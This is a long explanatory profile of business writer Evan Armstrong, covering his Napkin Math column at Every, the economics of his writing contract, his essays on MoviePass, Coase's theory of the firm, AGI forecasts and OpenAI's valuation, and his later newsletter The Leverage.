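# Evan Armstrong: from Every's Napkin Math column to The Leverage

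## Who is Evan Armstrong, and how did a business analyst come to write Napkin Math?

Evan Armstrong is an American business writer who analyses technology companies. From April 2021 to April 2025 he wrote Napkin Math, a column on finance and technology business models, for the media company Every. He then left to start an independent newsletter, The Leverage. Armstrong came to the column from strategy and operations jobs at startups and had written almost nothing before 2020.

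Every began in 2020 as the Everything Bundle, a pair of newsletters that Dan Shipper and Nathan Baschez wrote on the newsletter platform Substack. They announced its relaunch as Every on 26 January 2021, when it had eight newsletters and almost 2,400 paying subscribers (Every, 2021). In a founding letter on Every's site, Shipper and Baschez called the company a "writer collective" and placed it somewhere between starting a Substack and working for The New York Times. They argued that most people who know a business from the inside do not write, and that many good writers do not know business. By 2026, when the journalist Casey Newton interviewed Shipper for Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, Every had about 30 staff, published mainly on AI and sold its own software alongside the essays.

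Adam Keesling launched Napkin Math, one of the newsletters in the bundle, with Shipper and Baschez in May 2020. The archive page, Every's *Napkin Math*, lists early pieces on the Hertz bankruptcy, the cloud-software company Datadog and the language model GPT-3. Armstrong was the newsletter's second lead writer.

### From spreadsheets to a first essay

Armstrong grew up in rural Minnesota and has a bachelor's degree from Brigham Young University (Roush, 2025, *Tech journalist starts The Leverage*). He then held analytical jobs, which Keesling's handover note lists as venture capital, business operations and strategy, with spells at Substack and the vending startup Stockwell. Armstrong's own biography, on Boston University's *Evan Armstrong* page, adds that he worked with venture funds on finding and judging deals and helped grow several software companies past $10 million in annual recurring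 revenue. He has said that his only college writing class was in business writing, and that he got a C-minus.

Armstrong worked at Substack for a few months in 2020 and wanted to try the company's product, so he wrote a post on the ethics of dating-app design and sent it to about 50 people. He told Montag in *17,000 readers at Napkin Math with Evan Armstrong* that he also posted it on Facebook, the only social network he used, where it went "somewhat viral among my friends". He wrote more posts, which became a newsletter. He personally wrote to roughly the first 200 subscribers to thank them and ask what they wanted to read.

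That newsletter, People Speak, was more sociological than his later work. Armstrong ran it for about six months. He never turned on paid subscriptions, but some readers found his Venmo account and sent money anyway. (Shipper later wrote that Armstrong had never been paid to write before Every, which is true only if these tips don't count.) The mailing list was growing, and Armstrong was burning out. As a break, he took a freelance assignment for Every's Napkin Math column. The resulting piece, *Revenue* (2021), came out on 5 February as the second in an experiment called "Finance, but useful". *Revenue* explained how revenue differs from bookings and billings, for readers who run businesses but never trained in finance.

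Keesling was by then ready to leave, and Shipper and Baschez offered Armstrong the column. Keesling and Armstrong told readers about the change in *Announcing Napkin Math Fiscal Year 2021*. Armstrong kept his day job doing product marketing for a legal-technology startup. He was also studying for a master's in non-fiction writing at Johns Hopkins, a degree Roush lists as complete by 2025.

Accounts of Armstrong's deal with Every differ. In a 2026 profile for the newsletter Creator Spotlight, which a Korean-language blog reposted as *Evan Armstrong이 뉴스레터 비즈니스로 성공한 이유*, Pérez-González writes that Armstrong sold People Speak to Every in a "modest acquihire deal", meaning the purchase of a small business mainly to hire the people who run it. Armstrong's April 2021 post describes a six-month agreement as a contractor and mentions no sale. Both accounts could be true, since a company can buy a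 newsletter and also sign its writer, and Armstrong chose not to publish the full contract. Any purchase would have been small, since Armstrong later wrote that he arrived with "only a couple of hundred subscribers".

### The contract

On 22 April 2021, a week into the job, Armstrong published parts of his contract in an Every post titled "Am I getting ripped off writing at Every?" Few writers disclose their pay at all, let alone to the readers who fund it. The post is still the best evidence of what the move was worth.

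Every asked for two finance explainers a month and guaranteed at least $500 for each. Armstrong expected each post to take about 15 hours, so the guarantee came to roughly $33 an hour. He called this reasonable for an entry-level job, though consulting for startups on how to sell their products had paid him close to ten times as much. He also planned to write more than the minimum, about one article a week, which would take about 60 hours a month. If the guarantee covered only the two explainers, his guaranteed pay would drop to about $17 an hour.

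The attraction was the revenue share, not the floor. Armstrong would also receive 50% of the newsletter's revenue, with no cap. This was Every's usual offer to the lead writer of a publication, though Shipper and Baschez had described it in their founding letter as half of the profit from subscriptions, while Armstrong described it as half of the revenue. Half of the profit could be much less, because profit is what remains after costs. Armstrong could take a copy of the email list on leaving, but Every kept the Napkin Math name and could end the arrangement without giving a reason.

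A writer keeps about 90% on Substack and, by Armstrong's figure, 100% on Ghost, a rival publishing tool. He explained that he accepted half at Every because it would help him grow faster, through marketing, customer support and introductions to other writers' readers. He wrote that he needed only "2% more growth from Every" to justify the lower share. His example is a newsletter that starts with 2,500 readers and grows 5% a month on any platform, and he supposes that Every's help raises this to 7%.

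To check the claim, suppose income grows at the same rate as the mailing list and both newsletters start at the same size. After *t* months, the writer at Every earns 0.5 × 1.07^*t* for each dollar of starting revenue, and the writer on Substack earns 0.9 × 1.05^*t*. The writer at Every overtakes the writer on Substack when (1.07/1.05)^*t* reaches 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which takes about 31 months. If each newsletter starts with $100 of monthly revenue, each writer's monthly income would be as follows.

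| Month | 50% share, 7% growth | 90% share, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $90 |
| 6 | $75 | $121 |
| 12 | $113 | $162 |
| 24 | $254 | $290 |
| 31 | $407 | $408 |
| 36 | $571 | $521 |

The initial agreement ran for six months, when the writer at Every would be earning 62% of what the writer on Substack earned. The Every writer's total income since the start would stay behind for about 45 months. For the writer to catch up within a year, Every would have had to raise monthly growth from 5% to a little over 10%.

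So two points of extra growth do not justify the deal within any period a part-time contractor would care about. Armstrong partly admits this, calling the result with the extra 2% "better, but still not great". The deciding factor, which he mentions next, is that he was taking over an existing list. If two newsletters grow at the same rate, half of one equals nine-tenths of the other once the first is 1.8 times as large. For the 2,500-reader newsletter in the example, that means a list of 4,500. Napkin Math had 16,289. Even if Armstrong's own followers had been more than three times as likely to pay as those readers, the half share would have earned him more from the first month.

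Armstrong correctly concluded that total revenue mattered more than the writer's share of it, and quoted Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, on why growth matters more than fees. But Keesling and Every had built most of that revenue. A new writer starting a publication there from nothing would have faced the 31-month wait.

Every also offered benefits that a growth rate doesn't measure. Fadeke Adegbuyi, who joined the same month and added a few paragraphs to Armstrong's post, made no spreadsheet and gave the chance to work with a good editor as a main reason. Armstrong told Montag much the same later that year, crediting Baschez's editing with taking his pieces "from good to great". The 90% figure also leaves out the risk of writing independently. Fortune (2021) reported that the top ten writers on Substack made more than $20 million a year, by the company's count, but cautioned that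 not everyone could make even a living there. Armstrong had only a couple of hundred subscribers.

### The forecast and the move to full-time writing

Armstrong also built a fuller model that allowed for cancelled subscriptions and payment fees. He published its forecast of $13,562 a month from subscriptions by April 2022 and about $26,000 a month a year later, and wrote that he would be disappointed not to come close. At 60 hours a month, the first figure is about $226 an hour, still below the old consulting rate.

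For eleven months Armstrong wrote on nights and weekends, often until one or two in the morning. Some weeks he had only five hours for a piece, a third of what he had planned. On 23 March 2022, in Every's *BIG announcement incoming*, he told readers that he had quit his technology job to write Napkin Math full time. He judged that the column was now large and steady enough to live on.

Napkin Math had about 20,000 readers, but Armstrong had hoped to pass 40,000 by then. It had grown from 16,289 at about 1.9% a month, and reaching 40,000 would have taken about 8.5%. His example had assumed 5% for a newsletter with no help from Every. Armstrong wrote that he had no particular talent for winning subscribers, and that the plan of leaving growth to Every had worked only "*kinda*" so far.

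It is harder to judge whether the income forecast came true, because the number of readers on a free list doesn't show revenue, and Armstrong gave no monthly figure in the announcement. Later remarks from his yearly scoring of his own forecasts suggest that his income grew. In December 2022, he wrote in Every's *Should You Fire This Newsletter?* (2022) that writing paid the bills and that thousands of people paid for the newsletter, though they were subscribing to the whole bundle. A year later, within two years of going full time, he reported in Every's *Should You Fire This Newsletter?* (2023) that he earned more from writing than from the "fancy tech job". He named neither salary, so we can't tell whether he reached $13,562 on schedule.

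### What the column contained

The March 2022 announcement described three kinds of piece. Company breakdowns would appear twice a month for paying subscribers; earlier ones had covered Netflix, the coding school Lambda School and the restaurant-software firm Toast. Explainers of financial terms would come once or twice a month, about half of them free. Opinion pieces, also once or twice a month, would be free to everyone. Armstrong wrote these by letting an annoyance build until it turned into a rant, which he called the "George Costanza Method" after the irritable *Seinfeld* character. When he spoke to Montag in 2021, his most-read post was an opinion piece arguing that most people should not work at a startup, which he had written while working at one.

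The explainers came first, and Every had given them as its reason for reviving the column. Armstrong planned to work down the income statement, the report in which a company subtracts its costs from its revenue line by line to get its profit or loss. Revenue was already covered, so the next line was cost of goods sold (COGS), what a company spends directly on delivering what it sells. A bakery's COGS includes the cost of flour but not its accountant's fees.

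*COGS* (Armstrong, 2021), subtitled "How I Bankrupted MoviePass", opens with the company rather than a definition of the term. MoviePass sold a cinema subscription for just under $10 a month, and its subscribers grew from 20,000 to 3 million in a year. Armstrong was one of them. A seat at his usual cinema in Mountain View, California, cost $15, and he and his friends went at least once a week, so each of them cost MoviePass more than $60 a month. The company was "selling dollars for cents", and it had collapsed by 2019.

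Contemporary reporting supports Armstrong's story and suggests that he understated the losses. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, put ordinary ticket prices at $7 to $15 and found that MoviePass lost money on practically every customer. Armstrong wrote that the company burned through "tens of millions of dollars". Bach (2018) reported in *People Love MoviePass’s Prices. That’s Why It Might Not Survive* that MoviePass's parent company had spent an average of $21.7 million a month for seven months, or about $152 million, far more than it took in. At the end of April 2018, the parent company had $15.5 million in cash, enough to last about three weeks at that rate if no money came in.

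Armstrong then turns to the concept of COGS. Many successful technology companies lost money at first, and Google took three years to make a profit, but Armstrong calls it dumb to argue from this that MoviePass just needed more time. He says that argument is the very reason COGS exists. He asks the reader to picture two invented companies, Ding-Dong Inc. and Galaxy Brain LLC, which look the same if judged only by their first-year losses of $2,000 each.

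Suppose two companies each sell $10,000 of goods (the figures are made up, not Armstrong's). The first spends $11,000 on delivering them and $1,000 on everything else. The second spends $2,000 on delivery and $10,000 on everything else. Each loses $2,000. If sales and delivery costs double while other costs stay the same, the first company loses $3,000 and the second makes $6,000. They differ in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, which is minus 10% for the first company and 80% for the second. MoviePass had the same problem as the first company, but far worse. It took in $10 and paid out $60 on a customer like Armstrong, a gross margin of minus 500%, which no savings on servers or marketing could have fixed.

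Armstrong thought that with the easy funding of 2021, MoviePass might have lasted long enough to sell advertising and bargain with cinemas over ticket prices. Both remedies fit the lesson, since advertising adds revenue per customer and cheaper tickets cut the cost of serving each one.

The essay won over a commenter who had studied financial analysis for a master's degree and had greeted the column's new direction with a "meh". He suggested pairing each metric with a company that does well on it. Armstrong replied that he might try net dollar retention, a measure of how much existing customers keep spending, with the data company Snowflake. That July he published "Snowflake: How a Revenue Retention Behemoth was Built". By then the series had used a jeweller to explain gross margin and the office-rental company WeWork to explain EBITDA (profit before interest, taxes and certain accounting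 charges).

Armstrong rewrote the MoviePass essay in November 2023 as Every's *COGS* (2023) because he kept seeing startups get the costs of their AI products wrong.

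## How did Armstrong come to write about generative AI companies?

Armstrong wrote little about AI in his first year and a half writing Napkin Math. Every's index of his essays includes pieces on the decline of general-purpose business software (October 2021), crypto tokens as a replacement for company shares (January 2022) and the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a crypto art collection (March 2022). He also covered media companies such as Netflix and Spotify. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, became a regular subject only after September 2022.

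That month Armstrong had watched several product demonstrations. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, had come out on 22 August. A browser plug-in followed on 14 September. It could follow typed instructions to search for a house in Houston, update a company's sales records or run calculations in Excel. He wrote in Every's *When Creation Goes To Zero* that the plug-in "made me consider quitting my job to go work in AI", and that no technology had ever excited and scared him so much at once.

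"The AI Writer" comes from the same period, when most AI writing tools ran on GPT-3. According to quotations readers saved on Glasp, Armstrong expected the winners in publishing to be very prolific authors who shape their plots for TikTok and advertise on Amazon. He wondered whether he would one day see the post as "the obituary of my career". In *6 New Theories About AI*, published on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Armstrong (2022) described himself as obsessed with the subject. His colleagues were also turning to AI, and Every's archive for late January 2023 has three essays about it in eight days.

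Armstrong then tried the tools on his own trade in *OpenAI's Code Interpreter Is About to Remake Finance*, which Every published on 15 June 2023. Every re-ran the article in July, while Armstrong was on vacation, because OpenAI had just opened the tool to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that version is better known. Code Interpreter let users upload a file, which ChatGPT analysed by writing Python code. Armstrong tried it on Every's accounts. He reasoned that nearly every finance job consists of filling in a standard form and analysing the result, so a tool that does this for under ten cents a question could, in theory, do most finance work.

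The ten-cent figure is misleading because an analyst paid $50 an hour costs that much every seven seconds, so any answer that a person has to check costs far more than ten cents. Still, the essay connected the column's old subject with its new one, and a week later Every published his "AI Can Construct a Trading Strategy Now".

By spring 2024 AI had become the column's main subject. Armstrong published "The AI Wars Have Begun", on OpenAI and Meta, on 30 April, according to Every's author page. Essays followed on AI hardware, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google and Microsoft in May, and on Apple on 11 June. Including the two theoretical essays from that June, on company size and on artificial general intelligence, he published eight AI pieces in just over six weeks. In early 2025 he wrote about Nvidia on 24 January, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) on 30 January, and AI coding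 tools on 27 March. He called AI coding tools the fastest-growing software category he had ever seen.

### The cost of creating things

Armstrong's early essays share an argument based on the income statement. He reduces a company to three activities: creating a product, finding customers and distributing the product to them. He matches these to cost of goods sold, sales and marketing, and other operating expenses. He writes that the internet pushed the cost of distribution to zero and that AI will do the same to the cost of creation. Companies will then compete mainly on finding customers, he argues, and power will go to those with unusual ways of reaching them.

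Armstrong first applied this to all goods with a digital component, "aka everything". When he revised the essay as Every's *When Content Creation Goes to Zero* (2023), he described it as an effect on digital goods. He also cut the demonstrations, which looked out of date after six months.

Creation corresponds only loosely to COGS. A software company pays its engineers the same whether it has ten customers or a million, and accountants usually book that work as research and development. Its COGS is mostly servers and customer support. Generative AI lowers engineering costs but raises COGS, because the company pays for computing each time a customer uses the model. The added cost hardly seemed to matter in 2022, when a founder with thousands of customers told Armstrong that OpenAI's model was "stupid cheap", at a few hundred dollars a week. It did seem to matter by the time of his 2023 COGS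 rewrite.

Armstrong thought cheaper creation would mostly benefit companies that already have customers. Tableau, which sells software for charting data, can add a text box more easily than a startup can build all of Tableau. *6 New Theories About AI* has better evidence, from Every itself. Nathan Baschez had built Lex, an AI writing tool, on GPT-3 during nights and weekends. It drew 60,000 sign-ups in 23 days with no marketing beyond a tweet. Within two months, 492 people had joined a course on building copies of it. "Most AI startups are just SaaS startups wearing a tophat," Armstrong wrote, using the term for software that companies sell by subscription. Anyone could rent the same model, so he expected sales and marketing to decide which product won.

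Armstrong made an exception for startups that can learn from their own users. If a company retrains its model on feedback from its product, the model improves in a way that a rival renting GPT-3 can't copy. He thought such a company would probably have to own both the model and the product, though he was "open to being wrong" about that.

Armstrong also predicted that a few suppliers of AI infrastructure would take much of the profit, which is hard to reconcile with his account of open-source software. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its image generator, DALL-E 2, within a month of Stable Diffusion appearing as a free rival. Free copies push prices down for everyone who sells access to a model. Both claims can hold only if something else stays scarce, and Armstrong says computing power is the only thing holding copycats back. His prediction therefore depends on leading models remaining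 expensive to train.

Armstrong expected workers to suffer more than companies. He guessed that the browser plug-in alone would put 30% of sales operations teams out of work, and that tools like it would remove most entry-level analytics jobs once they were connected to other business software, in "a year or two". He attributed 99% of the disruption to people working alongside AI and 1% to AI that replaces human products outright. But if top performers no longer need support staff, as he argued, the support staff lose their jobs even though a human still does the work.

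Armstrong called it dumb to deny that many people would be hurt. He was more relaxed about AI images, which the subtitle of his August 2024 essay on "AI slop" calls "less harmful than you think". His February 2025 essay on the Vatican discussed the Catholic Church's view of how human intelligence differs from a machine's.

### The size of companies

After writing about what companies spend, Armstrong turned to why they exist in *AI Is Transforming the Nature of the Firm*, which Every published on 4 June 2024. The article applies a theory by the British economist Ronald Coase. (Armstrong dates Coase's paper to 1936, but it came out in November 1937, according to the business school IMD.) Coase asked why companies employ people. If markets are efficient, a company should be able to hire a specialist for each task and keep no staff.

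Coase's answer was transaction costs, the costs of using a market. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and make sure the supplier delivers. An employer avoids much of this by telling an employee what to do. But managing people costs money too, so a company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Armstrong's main historical example is the shipping container. Ocean freight once made up 12% of the average cost of goods, but its share is now almost negligible because every ship, train and crane handles the same steel box. Internet platforms did something similar for services. Uber finds the driver, sets the fare and keeps the ratings, so passengers don't have to search, haggle or police drivers themselves. In each case, though, everyone had to adopt one standard. Armstrong thinks AI is different because it can adapt to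 whatever system it is used with. It can read a program's documentation and write the code to connect it to another program. Where no such connection exists, it can click through the screens as a person would. He expected it to eventually understand what a user was trying to do and start the work without being asked.

Despite his essay's title, Armstrong never settles whether companies get bigger or smaller. A common reading of Coase's theory is that they shrink. Cal Newport, discussing the investor Naval Ravikant's use of the theory, explains that the internet makes it cheaper to find and hire outside contractors, so companies should need fewer employees.

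But AI can also lower the cost of managing work inside a company. Suppose the *n*th task costs *a* × *n* to manage internally, since each extra task is harder to coordinate than the last, and any task costs *m* to buy outside. The company takes on tasks until *a* × *n* = *m*, which gives it *m*/*a* tasks. If AI halves *m*, the company halves in size; if it halves *a*, the company doubles; and if it halves both, the company stays the same size.

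Armstrong's examples mostly concern *a*. He complains, for instance, about copying a finished article from his word processor into Every's publishing system. That work happens inside one company, and removing it would help Every grow. His examples therefore suggest larger companies more than smaller ones, which at least fits his aside that the "one-person billion-dollar company" won't work. He wrote a full essay about that idea in September 2024.

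Armstrong begins the essay by calling business strategy "bullshit" because no framework has proved universally predictive, and he recommends using several at once. By the end he suggests that AI "may be the last technology we ever need", a far stronger claim than Coase's work supports.

### The AGI essay

Armstrong ended *6 New Theories About AI* by admitting that everything he had written about AI might become moot if anyone ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He took up that possibility in *The AGI-in-2027 Thesis*, published in Every on 13 June 2024.

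Armstrong divides technologists into two camps. One sees AI as the next cloud or smartphone, a useful improvement that makes new software possible. His column had mostly taken that view. The other camp expects AI to reach AGI and then improve itself until it is far smarter than people. Its members disagree about when this will happen, how, and whether it "kills or empowers us". Armstrong takes no side on that last question.

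Armstrong writes that most investors and founders dismissed the second camp, but the biggest companies were acting as if it were right. Microsoft was planning a $100 billion supercomputer, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had AGI as their stated mission. These plans and missions are good evidence of what the companies believed, or wanted investors to believe, but weaker evidence that AGI was close, since companies that sell AI benefit when people expect a lot of it.

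Armstrong wrote the essay in response to *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired from its Superalignment team. As Armstrong summarises it, the central argument is that each tenfold increase in spending on training has brought a large and predictable leap in what language models can do, and that another two or three such increases, or 100 to 1,000 times the investment, would produce AI that can do AI research. That AI would then improve itself, with the equivalent of a hundred million automated researchers, to which Armstrong responds, "Sure! Why not?"

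The forecast holds only if the leaps keep coming and somebody keeps paying for them, though each costs ten times as much as the one before. Every's outline of the essay also lists a doubt about "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for gains from letting a trained model make better use of its abilities, for example by giving it tools.

Armstrong then turns to motive, reading the series as the work of "a spurned lover" trying to win back a lost position. He also points out that Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and remarks that online PDFs are a surprisingly good way to interest investors. It is fair to mention the firm, and readers should know about it, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is true. A motive matters most when readers have to take an author's word for something, and much of the scaling argument rests on trends that anyone can examine. A critique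 in Lawfare also mentions the fund, but it argues against AGI by 2027 from the limits of deep learning, the method behind current models, and that kind of objection could show that Aschenbrenner is wrong.

Armstrong also looks beyond motive to the claim itself. Aschenbrenner had written that virtually nobody was pricing in what was coming. Armstrong replies, "First off, rude," then concedes that if superhuman intelligence is three years away, "maybe those five-year financial models I've been making are bunk".

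This is a large concession, given how analysts value companies. They add up a company's future cash flows, giving less weight to later ones. If cash flow grows by 3% a year and analysts discount it at 10% a year, about 72% of the company's value comes from the years after the fifth, and 82% from the years after the third. If AGI arrived at the end of year three and changed the economy, an analyst could justify less than a fifth of the valuation.

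Events since have favoured the camp that most investors dismissed. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. People still directed that research, so Aschenbrenner's army of fully autonomous researchers had not arrived. But his forecast depends on AI helping to build its successors, and that was already happening. A financial model from June 2024 that treated AI as another smartphone would have left this out.

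### A trillion dollars or nothing

Armstrong's last big AI essay at Every, *OpenAI Is a Once-in-a-lifetime Startup*, appeared on 2 April 2025. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, which the essay calls the largest sum a private company had ever raised. The deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money, so the new investors were buying about 13% of the company. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users and 20 million paying subscribers. It projected $12.7 billion in annual revenue, and Armstrong expected it to lose $5 billion that year.

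The subtitle gives OpenAI two possible futures, "a trillion-dollar outcome—or nothing at all". Armstrong thinks the stakes are so high because all of OpenAI's success and funding were still nowhere near enough for its ambitions. He also acknowledges that Google, Anthropic and others quickly matched whatever it built.

If the subtitle is taken literally and OpenAI ends up worth either $1 trillion or nothing, an investor who buys at $300 billion breaks even on average when the chance of success is 30%. Anyone who thought the chance was higher should have bought.

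But the calculation leaves out several factors. OpenAI would have to sell more shares to fund its plans, and each sale would leave earlier investors with a smaller fraction of the company. They would also want a return for the time they wait. On the other side, a company can end up worth something between nothing and a trillion dollars. The table shows how much each factor changes the answer under illustrative assumptions.

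| Assumption | Chance of $1 trillion needed to break even |
|---|---|
| A trillion or nothing, with no wait and no dilution | 30% |
| Later share sales dilute investors by 20% | 37.5% |
| Investors wait five years and want 10% a year | 48% |
| Both the dilution and the wait | 60% |
| No wait or dilution, but a 40% chance that OpenAI ends up worth $300 billion | 18% |

So the same price could imply anything from a long shot to a better-than-even bet. The middling outcome matters most for Armstrong's claim because his subtitle rules it out. The commentator M.G. Siegler also thinks OpenAI has set itself up for a "completely binary outcome", and blames the size of its deals. But he adds that these deals have made the company nearly "too big to fail". If so, partners or governments might rescue a struggling OpenAI, and investors could keep something.

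OpenAI's valuation has since passed $1 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion in September 2026, while the company thought itself worth $1.5 trillion. They settled nearer the lower figure, as Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported on 7 November. Five days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated CNBC's higher total for the money raised.

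The $1.25 trillion valuation is about four times the valuation of April 2025, 19 months earlier. The 2025 investors have made somewhat less than four times their money because OpenAI has since issued new shares. The $1.25 trillion figure is based on OpenAI's sale of roughly 1.2% of itself, so it is not a final outcome. The buyers of that 1.2% would lose 20% in Armstrong's good ending.

### Every as a seller of AI

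The OpenAI essay includes an advertisement for Cora, Every's AI email assistant. Every had started selling its own AI products with Lex in 2022, and by 2025 its software was also bringing in readers. Haldar's *Writing is building, but software is now content* quotes Shipper as saying that Cora's waiting list had brought Every 10,000 new subscribers, which no article could do.

Armstrong had a personal stake in this business. He held equity in Every, and the notes to a September 2024 episode of its podcast *AI & I* promote his upcoming course on writing with AI. Every later sold advice as well. By February 2026, ten months after Armstrong left, Belcourt was its head of financial services consulting. *How Claude Code Is Transforming Finance* (Belcourt, 2026) describes Belcourt's work helping hedge funds and asset managers adopt AI. Armstrong had said Code Interpreter would remake the work of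 customers like these.

Every had a conflict of interest in covering AI companies, with incentives to be both favorable and critical. It made more money if readers believed that AI mattered. It also relied on AI companies for the models behind its products, which gave it a reason to go easy on them, and it competed with some of the startups that Armstrong was judging. Shipper has acknowledged part of the problem. He talked to Platformer about publishing a critical review of a model from a company that Every depends on, and argued that readers value Every because they don't trust AI companies to rate themselves.

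As with Aschenbrenner, Armstrong's interest is a reason to check his arguments, but they should still be judged on their merits. Some of them plainly didn't help Every. In November 2022, when Lex was a few weeks old and growing fast, he told readers that hundreds of people were learning to copy it and that larger software companies had the advantage. In 2023 he argued that AI looked like a bubble. He was also open about Lex being Every's own product, so readers could take that into account when he used it as evidence.

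## Why did Armstrong leave Every, and how does The Leverage work?

Armstrong left Every on 22 April 2025, twenty days after the OpenAI essay. He and Shipper told readers in *Where you can find my analysis going forward* (2025). Armstrong was starting The Leverage, a newsletter on technology markets that he would write alone. Roush reported that the first edition would come out five days later.

Shipper treated the departure as a success for Every. He wrote that helping the best writers get paid had topped his 2020 list of problems he could work on for ten years. He described Every as having turned Armstrong from an amateur into a professional who was now ready to work alone. He linked to the new newsletter's sign-up page and invited other writers to send two samples.

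Shipper said Armstrong had written "almost 500,000" words at Every, while Armstrong put the total at 423,513. Neither explained the gap, but Shipper was probably rounding generously, since Armstrong's figure is closer to 400,000. Armstrong's total works out to about 2,000 words a week for four years, and he had another job for the first eleven months.

### Why Armstrong went independent

In the announcement, Armstrong mostly argued that investors, founders and operators (the people who run companies day to day) needed better analysis, which The Leverage would provide. He wrote that AI was changing office work, a new American administration wanted to remake global finance, and few companies could go public, while startups with fewer than 20 employees were reaching tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

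Armstrong was already writing about technology markets at Every, so that doesn't explain why he left. He came closer when he wrote that he "just couldn't resist the urge to build something new". A year later, Pérez-González reported more specifically that Armstrong wanted to own the relationship with his readers completely. He couldn't do that at Every, because people who paid for his column were paying for the whole bundle, and Every kept the Napkin Math name under the 2021 contract.

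In 2021 Armstrong accepted half of the revenue because he needed Every's help to find readers. By 2025 many of Every's readers knew his work, so he needed that help less. If he had still been on the 2021 terms and could keep 90% of revenue on Substack, a newsletter that earned 56% as much as his column would have matched his old income. This figure is a rough guide, because his terms had probably changed since he acquired equity in Every. He was also giving up the editing and marketing that had made an even split fair.

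The move was still a gamble, since Armstrong had a young daughter and his wife was finishing a PhD. In a December 2025 issue, excerpted on the newsletter directory Reletter, he wrote that he had bet his "family's financial future" on *The Leverage* and called this "probably unwise".

### What readers get

The Leverage has free and paid editions. Every Sunday all subscribers get The Weekend Leverage, which covers the week's data, funding rounds and product releases in technology. Paying subscribers also get one or two longer strategy essays a week, according to *The Leverage* page in the SideStack directory. Armstrong formally launched a podcast in September 2025 after a trial interview that July. In 2026 he began investing heavily in YouTube video essays, hoping they would average at least 100,000 views, and held live events in Boston and New York.

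Armstrong told Pérez-González that he writes for "people who can sign million-dollar checks". He judges an essay by the cold emails, consulting offers and invitations to invest that follow it. He doesn't survey his readers to find out whether they can sign such checks, partly because he doesn't want readers who have time for surveys. The emails and offers show that some wealthy people read The Leverage, but not what share of subscribers they make up.

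Armstrong does little reporting of his own. He calls himself "a bottom feeder, taking the scraps" from other publications and assembling them into something new. He contributes by choosing which news matters and telling readers what to do about it. He does make research calls to test an argument and interview founders for the podcast, and in January 2026 he ran an exclusive interview with Adobe about its partnerships with startups that make video generators.

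Because the free edition has to sell the paid one, Armstrong worries about where to put the paywall. He decided that the best people in the world at this were "cam girls", who perform on webcam for paying viewers. He found a blog post about what to give away, written by a creator on the subscription site OnlyFans, and turned its advice into instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude checks where he has cut each essay and usually drafts a paragraph to go just before the cut. Armstrong never publishes the draft as written, but he uses it to work out what the paragraph needs to do. He says more readers now subscribe when they reach the paywall, though he gives no figure.

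### AI at The Leverage

Much of The Leverage's AI coverage is about who will pay for AI and whom it will replace. On 26 November 2025 Armstrong interviewed Quinn Slack, chief executive of the software company Sourcegraph, on *The Leverage Podcast*. Slack had put advertisements in a free version of Amp, the company's AI coding tool. Within a month the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $5 million to $10 million.

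Slack argued that a coding tool combines the strengths of Google and Instagram. Programmers keep it open all day, as people do with Instagram, and come to it with a particular need, as they do with Google. A programmer adding payments to an app, for example, is about to choose a payments company. Slack said advertisers would pay $500 to $1,000 for a programmer who clicked an ad and started using their product. Armstrong strongly endorsed the idea and thought advertising inside business software could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But he also saw that it could fail, because advertisers would leave if Slack couldn't prove the ads worked.

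Slack also argued that advertising could guarantee a minimum level of demand for AI computing. Technology companies were committing enormous sums to data centres without knowing whether enough customers would pay to use them. Slack reasoned that if advertisers paid instead, the tools could be free and would use any spare computing power.

Heavy use of chips doesn't guarantee a profit, just as full cinemas didn't save MoviePass. A free coding tool loses money unless each user brings in more advertising revenue than their computing costs. Slack's early sales figures leave out the cost of earning that revenue, so they don't settle this. The sales were also tiny compared with the trillion-dollar commitments Armstrong mentioned in his notes on the interview, since even $10 million a year is only 0.001% of $1 trillion.

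An October 2025 interview with Minna Song, chief executive of EliseAI, shows how far Armstrong had moved from his early view of AI startups. EliseAI makes software for landlords. Song had spent three months at the front desk of a New York property firm, where staff answered the same questions about rents and pets dozens of times a day. EliseAI automated those answers first, then connected its product to landlords' other systems so that it could book viewings, process applications and send repair requests. Finally, it gave away the customer database that older software companies charge for, because it earned its money from the AI.

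In 2022 Armstrong expected AI to help companies that already had customers. Now he wrote that established software companies could not defend themselves against this strategy, because they could add a chatbot but couldn't give away the product that brought in their revenue. His earlier view still partly holds, since EliseAI had spent years winning customers for a service that nobody else sold, and only then took on its rivals. Armstrong also noted that one bad repair decision could cost thousands of dollars, so landlords may not hand everything over to AI soon.

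The same month, in an interview with Flo Crivello, whose company Lindy sells AI agents, Armstrong returned to Coase's theory of why companies exist. He said AI had made code and writing cheaper, but nobody had yet shown that it made companies easier to coordinate, a point his 2024 essay had left unclear. Lindy, an early test of whether it could, had about 45 employees and thousands of its own agents, and Crivello guessed that in about two years it would spend more on AI models than on wages.

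Crivello thought reliability mattered most, and compared an agent to an automatic door that opens 98% of the time. People would give up on it and use the ordinary door beside it. Reliability matters even more in office work, because one task can take many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't correct itself, finishes a 20-step task only 67% of the time. To address this, Lindy checked each step and retried the ones that failed.

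By January 2026 Armstrong had an example of a company that trusted the software enough to cut staff. His essay "Dude, I Just Fired Half My Sales Team" takes its title from a remark by an unnamed founder, whom he described as "half-morose, half-relieved". The founder could no longer justify paying people for work that software did better. In 2022 Armstrong had predicted this kind of job loss in sales departments, but one example doesn't show how common it was.

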